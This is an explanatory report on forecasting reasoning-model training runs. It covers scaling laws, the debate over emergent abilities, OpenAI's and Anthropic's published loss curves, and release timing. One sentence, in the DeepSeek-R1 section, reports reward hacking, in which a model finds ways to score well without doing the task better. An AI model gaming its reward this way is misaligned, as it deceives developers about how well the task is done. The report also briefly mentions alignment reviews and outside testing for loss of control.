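# Forecasting Large Reasoning-Model Training Runs, and How Labs Time Their Release

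## How reasoning models are trained, and what scaling laws predict well

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. The companies that build the strongest ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, are called labs. A full-size training run costs so much that a lab can usually afford only one, so its staff try to predict the result from smaller runs. People outside the lab also try to predict it, but with far less information, since the lab's staff may use a finished model for weeks or months before anyone else can test it. What either group can predict depends a good deal on which result they care about and which stage of training produces it.

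### From pretraining to release

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of text, the training program changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little practice at carrying out tasks.

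Labs judge a base model by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text kept out of the training data. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is 0 for a probability of 1 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of guessing among seven equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both.

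The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, the model that made the approach widely known, but gave few details. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from a Chinese lab that publishes its models, explains the mechanics much more fully. DeepSeek started from a base model and gave it questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A simple program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward. An attempt's score is its reward minus the average of the 16 rewards, divided by their standard deviation. If four right attempts earn 1 and twelve wrong ones earn 0, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong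 one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. The model learns nothing from a question on which all 16 attempts succeed or all fail.

DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Both the pass rate and the length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length.

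The model from this experiment mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly on tasks that a program couldn't check. For the version meant for users, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran RL, trained it on selected good answers and ordinary writing, and ran RL again. In the second round of RL, some of the rewards came from two other models, one trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to score helpfulness and one trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe to score safety. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task better.

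A reasoning model's results also depend on inference compute, the computation the finished model uses to answer, which grows with the number and length of its attempts. OpenAI reported that on the same AIME problems, o1 solved 74% with one attempt each, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. A reasoning model's pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number and length of the attempts. Accuracy also rose smoothly with the amount of RL. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%.

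Labs do safety training at different stages. DeepSeek put most of it at the end, whereas OpenAI describes alignment work on GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, at every stage from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of attempts during RL. Testing can also begin before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests on snapshots from different points in training and on a version without safeguards. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

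Labs often use a model for their own work before they sell it. This is called internal deployment, whether or not the public ever gets the model. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and offered it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release gap is the time between a stated point in a model's training and its public availability, and its length depends heavily on the point chosen.

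### One score for models of different dates

Comparing a new model with one from two years earlier is hard because a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, no longer distinguishes between models once they all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on scores from 41 benchmarks.

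The method comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exams need comparable marks. Each model has a capability m, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. In Epoch AI's example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

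Anthropic computes its own version of Epoch AI's index. According to the *Epoch AI* section of an unofficial guide to the Mythos Preview system card, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so scores on the two indexes are not comparable.

### Scaling laws for pretraining

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a result, such as loss or pass rate, to compute, model size or data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

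C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a model uses about 2N operations to predict one token and about 4N more to work out how to adjust its parameters. That makes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND over all the training tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Epoch AI counts only those active parameters in N.

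Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two factors do not limit performance. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. The exponent for compute was about −0.050, and the trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

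Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and wrote the loss as a sum:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final pretraining loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, a and b are positive constants that the researchers fit to their runs. A/N^a and B/D^b together make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

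If the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Each further tenfold increase cuts what remains by the same 11%, so a thousand times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.15, or 0.71, a cut of 29%. The size of the cut depends heavily on the exponent and on which part of the loss it describes. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent to the whole loss, with no floor. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, a = 0.34, b = 0.28) imply that the reducible part alone falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15 when model and data grow in the best proportion, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it.

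The two groups also disagreed about how to use a larger compute budget. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, and attributed much of the difference to how the earlier study scheduled its training runs. Labs make smaller parameter adjustments as a run proceeds, on a schedule planned for the run's length, but the earlier study used one schedule for every run. Results measured partway through such a run are worse than those of a shorter run planned to end at that point, which made training a smaller model on more data look less worthwhile than it was.

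To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens (5.9 × 10^23 operations against 5.0 × 10^23, by the 6ND estimate). Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. This was a real forecast, because Gopher used almost 200 times as much compute as the largest run in one of their three methods. They acknowledged that they had made only one comparison at large scale.

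Their published constants were somewhat wrong because the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from their positions and colours on a chart, then refitted the formula to get E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that Chinchilla used, while the corrected ones imply about 20. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, made up of 1.82 for the floor, 0.08 for limited size and 0.08 for limited data (the terms are rounded). Gopher's is 2.00, with most of the excess over the floor in the data term. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided well between model size and data, would lower the loss only to about 1.92.

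Twenty training tokens per parameter is still the usual reference point, but few developers now need to aim for it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may train a small model on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

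The standard example of a successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used this fit to forecast the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, without using any partial results from the run. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

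OpenAI also forecast a measure closer to ability, the pass rate on part of HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions. It extrapolated from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, followed a power law. On that measure, going from a 1% pass rate to 10% counts for as much as going from 10% to 100%. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the method works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before training finished. It plotted the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and described its forecasts for four other groups as almost as good.

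GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems, and there was no forecast for the 15 hardest. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend was misleading. It tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Its report omits GPT-4's size and training compute, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit. Even so, forecasting a loss from runs with 1/10,000 of the compute is a strong result, and it depended on three conditions. First, OpenAI was predicting a smooth quantity, averaged over so many tokens or attempts that luck mostly cancels out. Second, it kept its method fixed, so the small models differed from GPT-4 in scale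 and little else. The dispute over training schedules shows how far a mismatch in method can throw off an extrapolation. Third, it could train many small models. A hundred models at 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute would together have used only 1% of what GPT-4 did, so OpenAI could train enough of them to fit a curve and notice when a point falls off it.

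## Why a predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

Long before GPT-4's training run ended, OpenAI had closely estimated how well the model would predict text, but it had a much vaguer idea of what the model would be able to do. A lower loss usually comes with better performance on tasks. But to predict whether the next model can fix a certain kind of bug, a forecaster has to convert the loss into a task score, and that conversion is far less reliable than the scaling law for the loss.

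### Small gains per step, large gains per task

Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of them must succeed, and the model has an independent chance p of getting each step right. Its chance of finishing the task is then p^50. At 95% per step it finishes about 8% of the time, at 99% about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%. A modest improvement in per-step accuracy, from 95% to 99%, therefore takes the model from rarely finishing the task to finishing it more often than not.

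Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to ask how long a task a model can finish. If it must succeed with probability s, the longest task has about this many steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, H is about 14 steps when p is 95%, 69 when p is 99%, and 693 when p is 99.9%. The last increase in p is less than one percentage point, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. A test of 200 single steps could easily miss this improvement, because we would expect about two errors from the 99% model and none or one from the 99.9% model.

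The formula assumes that reliability stays constant through a task and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, and it fell further as they added errors.

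Reasoning models did not become less accurate after their own mistakes, and they could carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four steps, while R1 managed over 100. The two come from the same base model, so pretraining loss cannot explain the difference. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. By the formula, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in per-step reliability would be enough to produce that gap.

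It is still unclear how reliability changes over the course of realistic tasks. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions) has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern as a declining failure rate. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half its tasks and 90% on the other half. Its average of about 95% would suggest a success rate under 8% at 50 steps, but the true rate is about 48%,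 with nearly all successes coming from the easy half.

Zhao also ran four preregistered experiments in which two open reasoning models did the same opening steps, either as the whole task or as the first half of a task twice as long. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version every time, and the longer lists in its prompt seemed to be the largest cause. So a forecaster who measures reliability on short tasks and raises it to the 50th power could get an estimate that is too high, because steps can get harder inside a longer task, or too low, because tasks differ and models can recover from mistakes.

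### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden improvements well before reasoning models existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. They collected dozens of examples and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until training compute reached 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, jumped at 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning helped only models trained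 with about 10^23 FLOP or more.

One of their cases shows how a flat trend can mislead even a model's developers. GPT-3 performed at chance at every size on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later rose above chance with a similar design and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. But compute alone does not determine the scale at which an ability appears. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200, a mid-sized PaLM model did better than chance where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it had fewer parameters and less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

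Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each right with probability p, the chance of an exact match is roughly p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is roughly L(1 − p). Take a five-digit answer with one token per digit. As p rises from 60% to 90%, exact matches rise from 8% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls gradually from 2 to 0.5. A small model with p = 30% would get about one answer in 400 exactly right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 problems.

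*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. With exact matching but many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. Of the emergent abilities that others had identified on BIG-Bench, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit or none. For the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when that multiple-choice score was replaced with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

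This is good evidence that the way tasks were scored produced many of the published jumps, though the paper says it does not rule out real jumps in ability. Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the effect. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved in models whose scores were still at chance, but they pointed out that the improvement did not let them predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

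That objection still holds, because a smoother metric helps only someone who already knows which metric to track and what level of it matters. If a scaling law predicts a per-step error rate of 2%, give or take one point, the forecast success rate for the whole 50-step task ranges from 22% to 61%. The level that matters also depends on the use. If a program can easily check the results, a 60% success rate may be enough, but an unattended system that must complete the task 99% of the time needs a success rate of 99.98% per step. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may identify the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, and that some measures, such as pass rates in programming, have no straightforward smooth substitute. OpenAI's GPT-4 coding forecast avoided this problem only for tasks that smaller models sometimes solved.

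Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) scored partly trained models on two exam benchmarks by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. All three measures began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random starting point. On a task that requires repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied from run to run, and some of the smaller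 models never learned it. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the ability.

Chance matters because a lab usually trains only one full-size model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained on an addition task split into two groups, one that could add longer numbers and one that could not. If only one model is trained at each size, the ability can therefore seem to improve smoothly or suddenly, depending on which group each model falls into. Among these small models, success became more common as size increased, and nobody has shown that frontier models vary this much.

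*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a way to predict when an ability will emerge in small models from earlier internal changes. The predicted intervals contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs on one new set-up and 9 of 10 on another. The method works only when researchers have named the ability and already know which internal change precedes it. By November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability, but not all.

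### From loss to a benchmark score

Forecasters usually predict a benchmark score by fitting loss against compute and then fitting the score against loss, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point at which the link to compute weakens. They tested five families of open models, each with at most 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

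ARC Challenge is a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. For about 90% of its questions, the log probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the answer options reduced that share to 40%, and scoring each question as right or wrong reduced it further.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but incorrectly if all of it is on one wrong option. Pretraining raises the probability of the correct answer fairly steadily, but the probability of any wrong option can vary by orders of magnitude. Schaeffer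 and colleagues found that the Brier score did not restore the correlation with compute, and they argue that averaging over questions does not cancel out these fluctuations.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

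The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On one question-answering task, models trained on one web dataset looked better than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Trends also varied between studies: CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one but followed a clean scaling law in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. The 39% figure covers one collection of tasks and the fitting methods of the time, so it is not a general success rate, but it does show that forecasters have to check each task before trusting a fit.

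*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size or architecture. This evidence does not show what those capabilities will be at a loss that no model has yet reached. The paper's own experiments also suggest that poor tuning spoils many small-scale studies. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of training settings per model size, they could see no scaling law for loss, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, small errors compounded when they extrapolated.

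Better ways of fitting the data also improve forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on records of many earlier training runs. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But the network needs the model's accuracy so far as input, so it can forecast the rest of a run more readily than a run that hasn't started.

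Pretraining loss also does not reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided loss altogether. They collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and looked for a few underlying measures that would account for the differences. Three were enough to explain about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. Their model has two parts:

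S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

task score ≈ σ(w·S + b)

S is the set of three capability measures and C is training compute. θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The weights w and the constant b are specific to each task, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses.

For their main test, they fitted the curves on 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, and much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. They also registered their formulas in advance and later found that they accurately predicted the scores of 20 newly released models. In a separate test, they predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from weaker models.

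These results are impressive, but the method requires the stronger model's scores on the common benchmarks. With those scores, a forecaster can often predict how the model will do on a harder task. To forecast a model that does not exist yet, the forecaster must first predict S from compute, which works only if the developer keeps turning compute into ability at the same rate.

### Averages, single tasks and abilities nobody tested for

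People who disagree about whether abilities are predictable are often talking about different forecasts. An average over many benchmarks is the easiest to predict. Ruan and colleagues found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and errors specific to one benchmark partly cancel in the average. If forecasts for 41 benchmarks were each off by about 10 points, independently of one another, their average would be off by only about 1.6. Errors that all the benchmarks share do not cancel. A new training method that raises every score would throw off the forecast of the average as much as the individual forecasts. Even a correct forecast of the average does not show which tasks the model will be good at.

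The score on a single task is harder to forecast than the loss. A forecast is likely to be accurate if smaller models already succeed sometimes, the test is large enough to measure low success rates, and the training data and scoring stay the same. If every existing model scores at chance, an accurate forecast is unlikely, because the results look the same whether the next model will solve the task or no model will for years. Long tasks need extra care because a small error in the estimated reliability of each step becomes a large error in the predicted final score.

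Nobody can make a specific forecast of an ability that no one has thought to test, because there are no earlier scores to extrapolate. For example, researchers had to think of asking models to write out their reasoning before they could find out at what scale it helped. Wei and colleagues noted that developers do not explicitly train for many of the tasks a model can perform, and that the full range is probably unknown. If equal loss on the same data brings equal capabilities, then a forecast of the loss determines in principle what the base model will be able to do, but nobody has a full list of those abilities. A forecaster can reasonably expect a much larger model to have some surprising abilities without being able to name them. Google DeepMind's paper describes deploying a model and watching how people use it as one of the best ways to discover new abilities, so some will be found only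 after training has ended.

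## What the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic show

Until late 2026, outsiders could hardly check how loss related to ability in the strongest models, because labs kept most of their losses secret. OpenAI and Anthropic then published their loss curves within two weeks of each other. The curves cover models from before the first reasoning models through to unreleased systems, so they show how well loss tracked ability once labs began adding large amounts of RL.

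### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. The two are equivalent because a program can store a token in about −log₂(p) bits if the model gave it probability p, so better predictions make smaller files. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

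The figures are log-perplexities, another name for the pretraining loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. Small drops in loss add up over a text. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 cuts the storage needed for 1,000 tokens from about 1,310 bits to 1,100, and makes a typical passage of 100 tokens about three million times more probable.

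Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70, a range extrapolated from recent progress. He adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that labs may not be testing for them today (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, but there is no known reason why that number should matter. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at any point on the curve (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

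The loss curve steepens sharply in 2026. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to Pachocki's window in two to four months.

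That forecast depends on what caused the bend. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. The user points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If this is right, the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, is a better guide to the future and would put the window nine to fifteen months away. The published curve has less than a year of data after the bend, which is too little to show whether this explanation is correct.

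### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, replied with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The fullest account of the data is in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has 0.237. Kaplan also included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026.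 The November model has the lowest loss, 0.225, and is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally.

Kaplan paired the losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI, on OpenAI's code* | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
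| *Anthropic, on Anthropic's code* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

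The index scores favour Anthropic somewhat, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in the public set-up. Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model, so the table can't show which company has the stronger internal system.

Anthropic's curve became steeper too. The loss fell about 11% in the nearly two years from the first Claude model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about 10% in the fourteen months to Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2, released later in 2026, lowered it by another 5%. Among the unreleased models, it fell more than 5% between August and November, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

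### Equal losses, unequal models

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. The difference must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mainly the RL that taught o1 to reason at length, and from the extra inference compute this reasoning uses. Scores also rise by 10.5 points across the three Sonnet models, with no change in loss.

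The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is worse for a forecaster, because ranking the two models by loss puts them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 was a larger model without o3's reasoning training. Its loss was 0.026 lower, a difference of more than a year of progress at OpenAI's earlier rate, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index and o3 scored 149. If a point on that index means about the same as a point on Epoch AI's, then on a benchmark with a difficulty halfway between those scores and the slope of 0.21 that Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, GPT-4.5 should score about 22% and o3 about 78%.

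In a smaller reversal within Anthropic's own data, the unreleased model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. Either model might have had more or better training after pretraining, and we can't tell which from the loss.

All of this is consistent with the scaling laws, which describe only the base model. Pachocki pointed out that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, does not reduce perplexity. A loss test requires a probability for each token immediately, so the model can't first write thousands of tokens of reasoning, correct mistakes and start again, as a reasoning model can on a benchmark.

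Loss and ability also sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous analyst nostalgebraist notes that the best scores on Epoch AI's public index began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, whose loss was barely changing at the time. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suggests was the same RL speed-up arriving later. OpenAI's loss then began falling seven times as fast in 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index.

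Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that three METR researchers suggest the gap between perplexity and capability measures may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Two models could then predict a single token equally well but perform very differently on a task that takes thousands. METR published this as a hypothesis in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. The hypothesis fits the o1 case well, but testing it would require scores for the same models at several output lengths.

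### Problems with the measurements

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but each company tested its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict, so the gap doesn't mean Anthropic's models are three times better at prediction. Kaplan advises comparing only the slopes of the two curves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 240. If one company's tokenizer (the program that splits the text) produces 240 tokens and the other's produces 320, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which makes its losses look lower. This also affects slopes, because any improvement is spread over more tokens, so percentage changes are safer to compare than absolute ones. Dividing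 the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for the difference, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

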